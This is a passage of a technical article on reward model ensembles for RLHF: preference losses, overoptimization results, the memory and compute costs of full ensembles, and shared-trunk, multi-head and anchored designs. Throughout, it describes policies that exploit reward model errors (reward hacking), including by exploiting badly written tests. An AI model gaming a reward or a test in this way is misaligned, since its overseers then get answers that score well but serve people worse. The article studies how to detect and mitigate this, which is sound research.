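# Low-cost reward model ensembles: shared trunks, multiple heads and LoRA adapters

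## What a reward model ensemble is and what it protects against

A reward model ensemble is a group of reward models that jointly score a language model's answers. A reward model is a language model modified to read a prompt and a response and output a number, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer the response. Developers use this number to train another language model, called the policy, to give better answers. But every reward model makes errors, and a policy optimized hard enough will learn to give bad answers that the reward model scores too highly. An ensemble relies on separately trained reward models making partly different errors, so that a bad answer overrated by one will probably not be overrated by all of them.

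A full ensemble of five reward models takes roughly five times the computation and memory of one, so researchers have built versions that need less of both because their members share most of their parameters. Judging these versions requires some knowledge of what a full ensemble does and how well it works.

### How a reward model learns preferences

Most of this work follows the method OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, its 2022 family of instruction-following models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote demonstrations of good answers for ordinary fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked competing outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict which output they would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the policy to produce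 outputs that the reward model scored highly. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The reward model is built from a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer turns its input into a long vector of numbers, called its final features, and its last layer converts these into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that last layer with a linear layer that has one output. This new layer, called the head, computes a weighted sum of the features. With 4,096 features, the head has 4,096 weights, while the rest of a large network has billions.

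Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a labeler preferred. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the probability of a preference to the gap between the two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward model's score. Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the labeler chose the other, so training widens the gaps that agree with the labels and narrows or reverses those that don't.

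This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. This is harmless with one reward model, but it makes scores from several models hard to compare. The lowest of five scores means little if each model has its own zero point. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of ensembles, fixes the zero point by adding a small penalty to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

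### Two ways to optimize against the score

The simpler method is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one, without any change to the weights. A larger n means more optimization pressure, which researchers express as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original policy's. The standard formula for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Sixteen samples give 1.8 nats and 12,500 give 8.4, so each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

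Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy's weights instead. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm takes a small step that makes high-scoring answers more probable. It then repeats this thousands of times, with the policy, the reward model and other networks all in memory. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score to keep the policy near its starting point:

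reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ the initial one and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm is then 4.6. With β at 0.01 the penalty is a negligible 0.05 points of reward, while at 0.2 it is 0.92, nearly the whole of the score gap that corresponded to a 73% preference.

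PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so readers can infer little about one method from a KL figure for the other. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, computed the best average reward attainable at each level of KL and found that best-of-n came close to that limit on two tasks, while PPO fell well below it. The drawback of best-of-n is that the system must generate n responses for every answer.

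### Overoptimization

Both methods aim at the reward model's score, which is only a stand-in for what people want. For a while the score and the true quality of the answers rise together. Past some point the score goes on rising while quality falls, and this is overoptimization. (Reward hacking is a broader name for much the same trouble.)

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take an enormous number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans, a design the field still uses. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy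 against a proxy and used the gold model to evaluate the policy's answers.

The gold score rose, peaked and then fell along a predictable curve. For best-of-n, it followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, α is the initial slope, and β (not the penalty strength above) sets how quickly the gains shrink and then reverse as d grows. The peak is therefore at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues fitted this form on values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

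Gao and colleagues think true quality falls, rather than just levelling off, mostly because answers drift away from the data the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy may have learned that length is good without limit, and optimization will push the policy to lengths where that is false. Noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. Picking the highest of many noisy scores partly selects for noise, but under simple assumptions that Gao and colleagues spell out, this only makes true quality rise more slowly than the score.

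Nothing forces the reward models in an ensemble to agree far from the training data, so their disagreement can serve as a warning that the scores there are unreliable. This kind of uncertainty is called epistemic uncertainty. It comes from having too little data, and more data would reduce it.

The other remedies help, but only to a limited extent. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy from the worst of the decline but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the proxy and gold design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that the best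 achievable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested, raises that square root by only about 40%.

A gold model is also a neural network, so its errors may resemble the proxy's in ways that a person's wouldn't. Testing against a gold model also can't reveal any mismatch between what labelers mark as better and what they actually want. The results are best read as evidence of how well a policy scores on the gold model, and as a plausible guide to how well it would serve people.

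### Combining several scores

An ensemble replaces the single proxy with k of them, called members. In the full version each member is a separate network with its own copy of every weight. During optimization every member scores the response, and a fixed rule turns the k scores into one reward. Three rules are common:

- The mean: add the scores and divide by k.
- The minimum: take the lowest score.
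- The mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation: take the average and subtract a penalty that grows as the members disagree.

If two members of an ensemble score a response at 1 and a third mistakenly scores it at 4, the mean is 2, the minimum is 1, and the mean minus one standard deviation (1.4) is about 0.6. A second response that all three members score at 1.5 would lose to the first under the mean but beat it under the other two rules, which is why they count as conservative aggregation.

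In theory, even plain averaging should help. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is optimized against the mean of n reward models, its true reward approaches that of a policy optimized against the ideal reward model. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the ensemble would halve it. The proof assumes that the members are independent draws whose errors cancel out on average, but real reward models trained on one dataset from one base model are not independent and share biases. The conservative rules don't need errors to cancel, and the minimum needs only one member that doesn't overrate the bad answer. Recent work still uses the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it over an ensemble in a method that trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate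 reward model.

### What five full reward models achieved

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024, reports the result that ensembles that use less compute have to match. The study kept the proxy and gold design but used openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and most of the main results used the 44-million-parameter proxies.

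Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting weights of the head and the order of the training data. These are small differences, and their effect was strikingly large for their size.

Coste and colleagues also made the task more realistic. Human annotators often disagree with one another around a quarter of the time, so alongside a clean dataset they made a second one in which they deliberately mislabeled 25% of the pairs. They compared a single reward model with the mean, the minimum and a penalty on disagreement. (Their penalty subtracts a multiple of the variance, the square of the standard deviation. On the example above, with a multiple of 0.5, it would take off 1 point.)

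With best-of-n at 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The abstract states the gain more cautiously, as "up to 70%". Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalizing their variance prevented overoptimization in both conditions, but taking the mean still led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

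A percentage change in a reward score depends on where the scale has its zero, so win rates are a steadier measure. On noisy labels, the gold model scored the ensemble's best-of-n answer higher than a single model's about 58% of the time at 44 million parameters, whichever rule combined the scores. At 1.3 billion parameters, it did so 72% of the time for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty. The improvement is solid, but at 44 million parameters, the size behind the 75% figure, it is much less dramatic than that figure suggests. The gain did not shrink as the reward models grew, at least up to the size of the policy.

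Overoptimization was harder to prevent under PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but didn't stop it. With a small penalty of 0.01, they stopped it without noticeably reducing quality, and one run of 10,000 steps, over three times the usual length, stayed stable. The ensemble's practical value under PPO is that it lets developers use a smaller penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, twenty times larger, which prevented much of the improvement the policy could have made.

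During PPO with noisy labels, the spread of scores among the ensemble members grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy optimized their mean score, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers on which the members disagreed. With the variance penalty, the spread grew by only about 20%. Among the single models, the one with the worst validation loss (the error on held-out pairs) did not overoptimize in best-of-n sampling, while others with better losses did. A developer with five reward models therefore can't rely on validation loss to pick the robust one in advance and discard the rest.

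Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of three, four and five members. Four did noticeably better than three, and five did about as well as four in most cases. They expected diminishing returns beyond five, which is reasonable, but they didn't test larger ensembles. Four or five members became a natural target for designs that need less compute or memory.

These reward models were small. Five copies at 44 million parameters total 220 million, about a sixth of one copy at 1.3 billion, so Coste and colleagues could fairly describe fine-tuning several copies as relatively inexpensive compared with pretraining a bigger model. The reward model that Aouad and colleagues used as their gold standard has 70 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the 44-million-parameter model. Five copies of it would hold 350 billion parameters, so there is a strong case for sharing parameters at that scale.

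Sharing parameters is risky, however, because an ensemble's protection comes from members disagreeing about bad answers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even full ensembles fall short when their members inherit the same mistakes from a common pretrained base. More generally, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that averaging does not reduce an error common to all members, and that such an error produces no disagreement that would reveal it. Members that share most of their weights also have more opportunity to share errors. The value of every low-cost design therefore depends on how much of the benefit that Coste and colleagues measured remains when the members share parameters.

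## What a full ensemble costs during reinforcement learning

A full ensemble of k reward models requires the developer to train k models instead of one, provide memory for all of them while the policy learns, and run each one on every response the policy generates. It helps to count these requirements separately because a reinforcement learning run can exhaust its memory while compute is still available, and because some remedies reduce one requirement by increasing another.

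### The models in a training run

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, divide each round of reinforcement learning into three stages: generation, assessment and training. PPO needs four models for this, usually transformers of much the same design:

- The policy, also called the actor, writes the responses and learns from the results.
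- The critic predicts, at every token, what reward the response will eventually earn. PPO makes a response more probable if it beats this prediction. The reward to expect changes as the policy improves, so the critic has to keep learning as well.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the initial policy. It supplies the probabilities π₀ for the KL penalty.
- The reward model is also frozen, which keeps the policy's target fixed.

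Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the main alternative to PPO, doesn't use a critic. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so a response counts as good if it scores above its group's average. Besta and colleagues note that recent reasoning systems often use GRPO, largely because dropping the critic frees memory.

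### Memory

A trained model takes up far more memory than a frozen one. In mixed precision, where most of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, each trained parameter typically needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the standard optimizer. A frozen parameter needs only the 2 bytes for its weight. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the open-source training system verl, likewise distinguishes the policy and critic, which are trained, from the reference and reward models, which are frozen.

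A 7-billion-parameter (7B) model therefore takes 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen. PPO with one reward model uses two trained models and two frozen ones, for a total of 252 GB. Four more reward models add 56 GB, raising the total by 22% to 308 GB. GRPO has no critic, which saves 112 GB, so the same 56 GB raises the total by 40%, from 140 GB to 196 GB.

The proportional increase in memory is much larger when developers train the policy with adapters. Many freeze the policy's original weights and train only these small added matrices. The frozen weights can then also serve as the reference model, since switching the adapters off restores the initial policy. Without a critic, the run needs 14 GB for the shared base and 14 GB for one reward model, or about 28 GB, plus a little for the adapters. Five reward models triple the total to 84 GB, which is too much for one 80 GB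 GPU, although the version with one reward model fits comfortably. Best-of-n sampling, which trains nothing, needs the same 28 and 84 GB. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* that they could not run PPO with three separate 7B reward models.

These totals leave out working memory, which can be large. Training must store intermediate results for the backward pass, and generation keeps a cache of past computations for every token in every unfinished response. In a 7B model with 32 layers and 4,096 features, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or half a gigabyte for a response of 1,000 tokens. The 56 GB that four more reward models occupy would hold the caches of about 100 such responses. GPUs generate text much more efficiently in large batches, and *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues,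 2024), a paper on another open-source training system, observes that systems which put all the models on the same GPUs leave too little memory for such batches. Even an ensemble that fits in memory can therefore slow the run down by leaving less room for the cache.

Reducing PPO's memory use can also make it much faster. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) started from PPO with adapters on the policy and critic but four separate base models, which took 53 GB for a 7B model. Their design, Hydra, reduced this to 16 GB by using one base model. They first trained it with two heads, one to predict the next token and one to output a reward. During PPO, they added separate adapters for the policy and critic. With the adapters off, the network served as both the reference model and the reward model. The freed memory let them process four samples at a time instead of one, and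 the time per sample fell from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds.

Hydra's effect on quality was mixed. With a 7B model, its average win rate against the other methods, as judged by GPT-4, was 56%, compared with 51% for PPO with four base models. With a 1.3B model, Hydra averaged 52% and PPO 57%. A variant in which policy and critic shared one set of adapters did worse than Hydra at both sizes.

Hydra saves memory by sharing between different roles, so it doesn't reduce the memory needed for an ensemble of separate reward models. Adding four such models to Hydra's 16 GB would bring the total to 72 GB, four and a half times the original. A full ensemble takes up a larger share of memory when the rest of the run uses less.

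### Computation

Researchers usually estimate computation from the number of parameters, N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that a forward pass takes roughly 2N operations per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes about twice as many because it computes gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025) explains. An update needs both passes, or about 6N operations per token.

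For each token of a response, PPO uses 2N FLOPs to generate it, 6N to run the critic, reference and reward models on it, and 12N to update the policy and critic, for a total of 20N. Each additional reward model adds 2N, so five reward models bring the total to 28N. GRPO has no critic, so it uses 12N with one reward model and 20N with five.

| Setup | Memory, one → five reward models | Operations per token, one → five |
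|---|---|---|
| PPO | 252 → 308 GB (+22%) | 20N → 28N (+40%) |
| GRPO | 140 → 196 GB (+40%) | 12N → 20N (+67%) |
| GRPO, policy trained with adapters | 28 → 84 GB (+200%) | 10N → 18N (+80%) |
| GRPO, 70B reward models | 266 → 826 GB (+211%) | 30N → 110N (+267%) |

Here N is 7 billion, the size of the policy. Training with adapters takes only about 4N compute per update because the frozen weights need no gradients. In the last row, the models are no longer all the same size. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a 7B policy with 70B critic and reward models for better alignment, and with reward models that large, the ensemble uses most of the compute. With reward models much smaller than the policy, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the ensemble adds almost no compute.

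The figures also assume that the algorithm uses each response for a single update. PPO often makes several passes over a batch, and with four passes the ensemble would raise the total from 56N to 64N, or 14%. Some systems save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them, which adds a forward pass to every update, as *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes. With one update per response, the ensemble would then raise PPO's total from 24N to 32N. The 2N rule also ignores the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. For a model with 4,096 features, that part stays fairly small up to tens of thousands of tokens, and it adds compute to every model's pass, so it changes the percentages little.

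None of this includes training the reward models, which can take more operations than all the scoring. Hu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 200,000 preference samples and then ran PPO on 80,000 prompts. If each sample is a pair, one pass over the data covers 400,000 responses at 6N operations per token. Scoring one response to each of the 80,000 prompts takes 2N operations per token. If the responses are similar in length, training four more members would take 15 times as many operations as scoring with them. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, which lowers this ratio (to about two with eight responses). More passes over the preference data raise it. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained each member of their full ensemble for three passes.

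Training is still the easiest of the three requirements to manage. The members don't interact during training, so a developer can train them one after another on the same GPUs and reuse them in later runs. Developers can also skip training by downloading several openly available reward models, but the other two requirements remain.

### Why the run slows down less than the arithmetic suggests

A 40% increase in operations should lengthen PPO by less than 40%, because a reward model uses the GPU more efficiently than the policy does when it generates text. The policy writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it, so a 1,000-token response takes about 1,000 sequential passes through the network. Each pass reads all the weights from memory to produce one new token per response, which leaves much of the GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. A reward model processes all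 1,000 tokens of the finished response in parallel, in one pass.

In Hu and colleagues' timings at 7B, generation took 56% of PPO's time, although it accounts for a tenth of the operations by the count above. Running the finished responses through the other models accounts for 30% of the operations but took 7% of the time at both 7B and 70B.

If a developer ran five reward models in sequence on the GPUs that previously held one, and the whole stage took five times as long, the round would become 28% longer at 7B and 29% longer at 70B. These are upper limits, because the reference model shares the stage and still runs only once. The limit depends on the setup, and at 34B, where the stage took 21% of the time, it would be 85%. A developer should measure the stage's share in their own system before deciding that an ensemble adds little time.

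### Running five copies without sharing parameters

The memory figures above assume that all five reward models stay on the GPUs throughout the run, but they don't have to. Frozen models need no gradients or optimizer data, and Besta and colleagues point out that this makes them easy to move, compress or serve from other machines.

The simplest arrangement is to score in sequence, with each reward model scoring the whole batch before the next one replaces it. The GPUs then need room for only one reward model, but the total scoring time is the sum of the models' times. If the models ran in parallel on separate GPUs, scoring would take only as long as the slowest model. Scoring in sequence also requires storage for the models not in use.

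Weights that aren't in use are usually moved to the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than a GPU's. This is called offloading, and OpenRLHF has a setting that does it for the reference and reward models. At 25 GB a second, a realistic speed for the connection, copying a 7B reward model back to the GPU takes a little over half a second, and copying five takes about three seconds. Hu and colleagues needed 471 seconds for a round of 1,024 prompts at that size, so loading each model once per round would add little time.

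Offloading adds a lot of time when the system repeats the transfer for every small batch. Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier system, in which they offloaded the parameters of the reference and reward models and split them across all the GPUs. At 70B parameters, DeepSpeed-Chat's scoring stage took 2,013 seconds, about six times as long as OpenRLHF's 323. The two systems differ in other ways too, so offloading doesn't explain the whole difference.

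Offloading reduces the GPU memory needed for a full ensemble to roughly that of a single reward model, but it requires more main memory (700 GB for five 70B models) and makes the scoring stage longer. Ahmed and colleagues describe full ensembles as infeasible for sufficiently large models because of their memory requirements, but that seems too strong for a developer who can schedule the models well. Offloading does not reduce the number of operations or the resources needed to train the members.

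Another option is to give each reward model its own GPUs. In the 7B configuration of Hu and colleagues, the reward model had two of the 16 GPUs. Giving two GPUs to each of five reward models would raise the total to 24, which is 50% more, and keep the scoring time about the same. The reward GPUs would be idle most of the time. The scoring stage took 7% of the round, so the two GPUs in the original configuration were idle for at least 93% of it.

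A reward server can make better use of the GPUs. *Reward Loop*, by Ding, in the current verl documentation, describes two modes. By default, the reward model shares GPUs with the policy and starts only after the policy has finished the whole batch. In standalone mode, it runs on separate GPUs and scores each response as soon as it is complete. Because responses vary in length, the server can score short ones while the policy is still writing long ones, so much of the scoring does not lengthen the round. Verl also provides a router that lets a developer's own reward function reach several reward models through one address. For an ensemble, that function would have to call every member and wait for the slowest before taking the minimum or mean of their scores.

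VeRL-Omni, a related system for training image generators, offers the same choice. Its *Async Reward for Diffusion Training* explains that separate scoring shortens a round when the reward model is slow enough to add noticeable time and enough generation remains for scoring to run alongside it. *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service*, also from VeRL-Omni, adds that several experiments can share one reward server. Sharing is probably the best way for a team that runs many experiments at once to reduce idle GPU time.

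Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits a 7B reward model takes 3.5 GB, so five take 17.5 GB, compared with 14 GB for one at the usual 16 bits. No other method here keeps five separate models on the GPU in so little memory. But each model still has to process every response, so the number of operations stays about the same, and rounding the weights changes the scores. A small shift in every score may not matter under the mean, but the conservative rules depend on differences between members, and rounding can create differences unrelated to uncertainty about the response. A developer should therefore check both the accuracy and the spread of scores before and after quantization.

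### How recent practice changes the sum

Dropping the critic reduces the resources needed for the rest of the run, so a full ensemble takes up a larger share of the total, as the table shows. Other changes in 2025 and 2026 have had a larger effect because they replace the reward model described so far.

For many tasks developers no longer need a learned reward model at all. A program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run tests on generated code. Besta and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treat it as the main method behind recent reasoning models. There are no members to train or hold in memory, and k copies of the same test would give k identical results. (The policy can still exploit a badly written test, but an ensemble of reward models is not the natural remedy for that.)

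Learned reward models are still used for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as general helpfulness. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, includes a training stage for such tasks. The reward in that stage combines a length penalty with the score from a single openly available 8B reward model, which the developers did not have to train. Four more models of that size would have added 64 GB of weights at 2 bytes per parameter.

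The calculation changes most for generative judges, which are language models that read a response, write out their reasoning and then give a score. An ordinary language model can do this with suitable instructions, so a judge may need no training. But it has to write its reasoning one token at a time, so it is slower and takes more compute to run than an ordinary reward model.

An example in verl's documentation lets the judge write up to 4,096 tokens for each score. Suppose a judge with N parameters reads a response of 1,000 tokens and writes 4,000 tokens about it. That takes about 10,000N operations, compared with 2,000N for an ordinary reward model of the same size. The rest of the GRPO work on this response takes another 10,000N, so the total is 20,000N with one judge and 60,000N with five. The judge also needs 4,000 passes in sequence, four times as many as the policy needed to write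 the response. Five judges on separate GPUs could work at the same time, but each would need its own weights and cache. If they ran one after another, scoring would take far longer than generation.

Judges can also be much larger than the policy. redai-infra's *Generative Reward Model (GenRM) Example* uses a judge with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. The Chinese version specifies a 4B policy, trained with GRPO, that shares GPUs with the judge. The policy's training weights move out of GPU memory while the judge runs, and the judge moves out before the next update. At 2 bytes per parameter, the judge takes 60 GB, nearly as much as the 64 GB needed to train the policy. Five different judges of this size would take 300 GB, even though each does only about as much arithmetic per token as a 3B model.

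A developer can avoid the additional memory by running one judge several times independently, since a judge that samples its words at random will produce different reasoning each time. This needs only one copy of the weights in memory, but every verdict still requires a full generation. The verdicts will also tend to share the judge's mistakes because they all come from the same weights.

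## Several heads on one shared trunk

The cheapest way to get several scores from a reward model is to keep one copy of the large network and duplicate only its last layer. A multi-head ensemble has one transformer, called the trunk, and k heads that each turn the trunk's final features into a score:

r_i(x) = H_i(F(x)), for i = 1, …, k

Here x stands for the prompt and response together, F for the trunk and H_i for the i-th head. If the trunk has M parameters and each of the k heads has L, the ensemble has M + kL parameters, compared with k(M + L) for an ensemble of k full reward models. On a 7B trunk with 4,096 features, a linear head adds 4,096 weights, or about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight. Five heads have about 20,000 weights in total, whereas four more full reward models would add 28 billion.

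The heads all use the same features, so one forward pass through the trunk is enough for all of them. Each head needs about 8,000 operations per response, while the trunk needs about 14 billion per token. During reinforcement learning, a multi-head ensemble therefore takes practically the same memory and time as a single reward model.

Reward models such as ENCORE also have several heads, but each head rates a different attribute of the response. One might rate helpfulness and another safety. If clear instructions for a burglary score high on the first and low on the second, both scores may be right, and more data wouldn't remove the difference. The heads of an ensemble all estimate the same quantity, so when they rank two responses differently, at least one is wrong.

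### Frozen and trained trunks

Developers can freeze the trunk and train only the heads, or train everything together. With a frozen trunk, they can run each training response through the network once and store its features, which take up about 750 MB for 46,000 pairs of responses. Training many heads on the stored features is then quick, and developers can add more heads later without changing the trunk.

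The drawback is that the heads can only use the features the trunk already provides. A general language model learned its features for predicting text, and they may not separate good answers from bad ones very well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, found that methods with frozen trunks benefit greatly from a trunk already fine-tuned as a reward model.

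Training the trunk along with the heads takes about as much compute as training one ordinary reward model, because all the heads share the forward and backward passes through the trunk. Zhang and colleagues call this design a linear-layer ensemble. But the heads influence one another through the trunk. The gradient that reaches it is a weighted average of the heads' weight vectors, so training moves the features of preferred responses in the heads' average direction. If the heads start from random weights, nearly all of them will score a response higher when its features move in that direction. Changes to the trunk can therefore make every head fit the training pairs while the heads barely change. The heads may still differ in other directions, but they will tend to agree about whatever features the trunk has learned to associate with quality.

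### Why linear heads on a frozen trunk become identical

A frozen trunk maps each response to a fixed feature vector z, and a linear head with weights θ gives the response the score θ·z. The score gap for a training pair is θ·δ, where δ = z⁺ − z⁻ is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair, log(1 + e^(−θ·δ)), is convex in θ, and so is its sum over all pairs. The total loss therefore has no separate local minima where different heads could end up.

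The curvature of the loss, as *RewardUQ* writes it, is

H = Σ w · δδᵀ + λI

where the sum runs over the training pairs. (H without a subscript is the matrix of curvatures, called the Hessian, and not a head.) The number w is the slope of the sigmoid at the pair's score gap. It is always positive, so every pair adds curvature along its own δ. The term λI comes from weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² that pulls the weights towards zero. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, which leaves the loss with exactly one minimum. Heads that train to convergence on the same pairs all end up there, wherever they started. Five such heads are one reward model stored five times.

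Without weight decay, some differences can survive. The gradient for each pair is a multiple of its δ, so plain gradient descent can move the weights only in directions that combinations of the training differences can produce. Mathematicians call this set of directions the span. Any part of a head's initial weights that lies at right angles to the span never changes. Within the span, the heads still converge to the same weights, provided the labels are noisy enough that no head can rank every pair correctly. (If a head can, the weights grow without limit, but the heads gradually align with one another.)

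How much the heads can differ therefore depends heavily on the number of pairs. Six hundred pairs span at most 600 of 4,096 directions, so the heads can still differ in at least 3,496. With 46,000 pairs, the differences will usually span the whole space, and any remaining disagreement comes from stopping training before convergence. Near the minimum, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between two heads by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature in that direction. If ηh is 0.01, less than 1% of the initial difference remains after 500 steps. If it is 0.0001, 95% remains. These results hold only roughly for Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately and can therefore move the heads outside the span.

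Linear heads disagree mainly about features that rarely differed between the two responses in a training pair. Suppose a trunk has two features, one for the length of a response and one for an unusual writing style. The responses in each pair differ in length but never in style. Two heads both learn a weight of 2 for length, while their weights for style stay at their initial values of 0.5 and −0.5. If the policy starts to write in the unusual style and the style feature reaches 4, one head adds 2 points and the other subtracts 2. Taking the minimum of the two scores then discourages the change.

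If the policy instead writes longer and longer responses, both heads raise their scores by the same amount and their disagreement stays at zero. Small differences between the heads wouldn't help much. With length weights of 1.8 and 2.2, the minimum score still rises with length, only a little more slowly. Most current transformers normalize their final features, which limits how far a feature can go but still leaves the policy an incentive to increase it. The heads' failure to disagree in such cases is a serious limitation, because Gao and colleagues thought this kind of error, a familiar feature taken too far, was behind the fall in true quality.

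### Ways to keep the heads apart

The simplest way to make the heads differ is to initialize each one randomly, which adds no overhead. With linear heads on a frozen trunk, these differences fade as training continues. They are more likely to last if developers also train the trunk or stop early.

Bootstrapping trains each head on its own random sample of the dataset, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct pairs, some of them more than once. On a shared trunk, this needs no additional forward passes, only a separate weight for each pair in each head's loss. Because the heads minimize different losses, they converge to different parameters even when the losses are convex. Their predictions differ most where few pairs determine the answer, and these differences shrink as the dataset grows, as epistemic uncertainty should.

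A more drastic version, in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), assigns each training sample at random to one of five heads, so each head trains on a separate fifth of the data. This probably makes the heads differ more, but each one learns from much less data.

Another option is to replace the linear heads with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with hidden layers. *RewardUQ* uses 20 of them, each with two layers of 128 nodes. On a trunk with 4,096 features, each head has about half a million weights, so 20 heads add roughly 0.15% to a 7B model. With MLP heads, the loss is no longer convex, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. The heads can also curve differently outside the training data, so they may disagree even about a familiar feature such as length when its value is far beyond the training range. *Efficient Exploration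 for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) also puts MLP heads on a pretrained model's features, but uses their uncertainty to choose which responses people should label next.

None of this guarantees that MLP heads will stay different, so *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that anchors each head to its own random starting point. With k heads, the full loss is

loss = (1/k) Σᵢ [ BT(θᵢ) + (λ/d) · ‖θᵢ − θᵢ⁰‖² + (γ/n) · Σ (rᵢ(x, y⁺) + rᵢ(x, y⁻))² ]

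BT is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the n training pairs. θᵢ⁰ denotes the head's initial weights, d is the number of weights in a head, and the inner sum runs over the pairs. The constants λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties.

The anchor works like weight decay, except that it pulls each head towards a different point instead of towards zero. For linear heads, if the data contribute curvature h in some direction and the anchor contributes a, the heads keep a fraction a/(a + h) of their initial difference in that direction. They keep all of it where the pairs contain no information, since h is zero there, and 10% where h is nine times a. The differences that remain don't depend on how long training lasts, unlike those that remain after early stopping.

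The last term in the loss centres the scores around zero. Eisenstein and colleagues used this penalty to fix a reward model's zero point, and it is especially important with several heads. Suppose three heads agree on every score gap, but their zero points are at 0, 2 and 5. Their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 on every response, although the heads don't disagree about anything that matters. The lowest score also always comes from the first head, so taking the minimum protects no better than using one reward model.

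Anchoring makes this problem worse. The features that two responses share, such as those that describe the prompt, cancel out when the loss compares the responses. The training pairs therefore don't determine how a head should weight these features, and the anchor preserves their random initial weights. The centring term discourages the resulting offsets. *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial and often overlooked, although the best settings in its own search omitted centring for three of the ten base models and the anchor for two.

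Random prior networks achieve something similar to anchoring by changing the head instead of the loss. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, pair each trainable head g_i with a second network f_i of the same shape, which they initialize at random and never train. The score is

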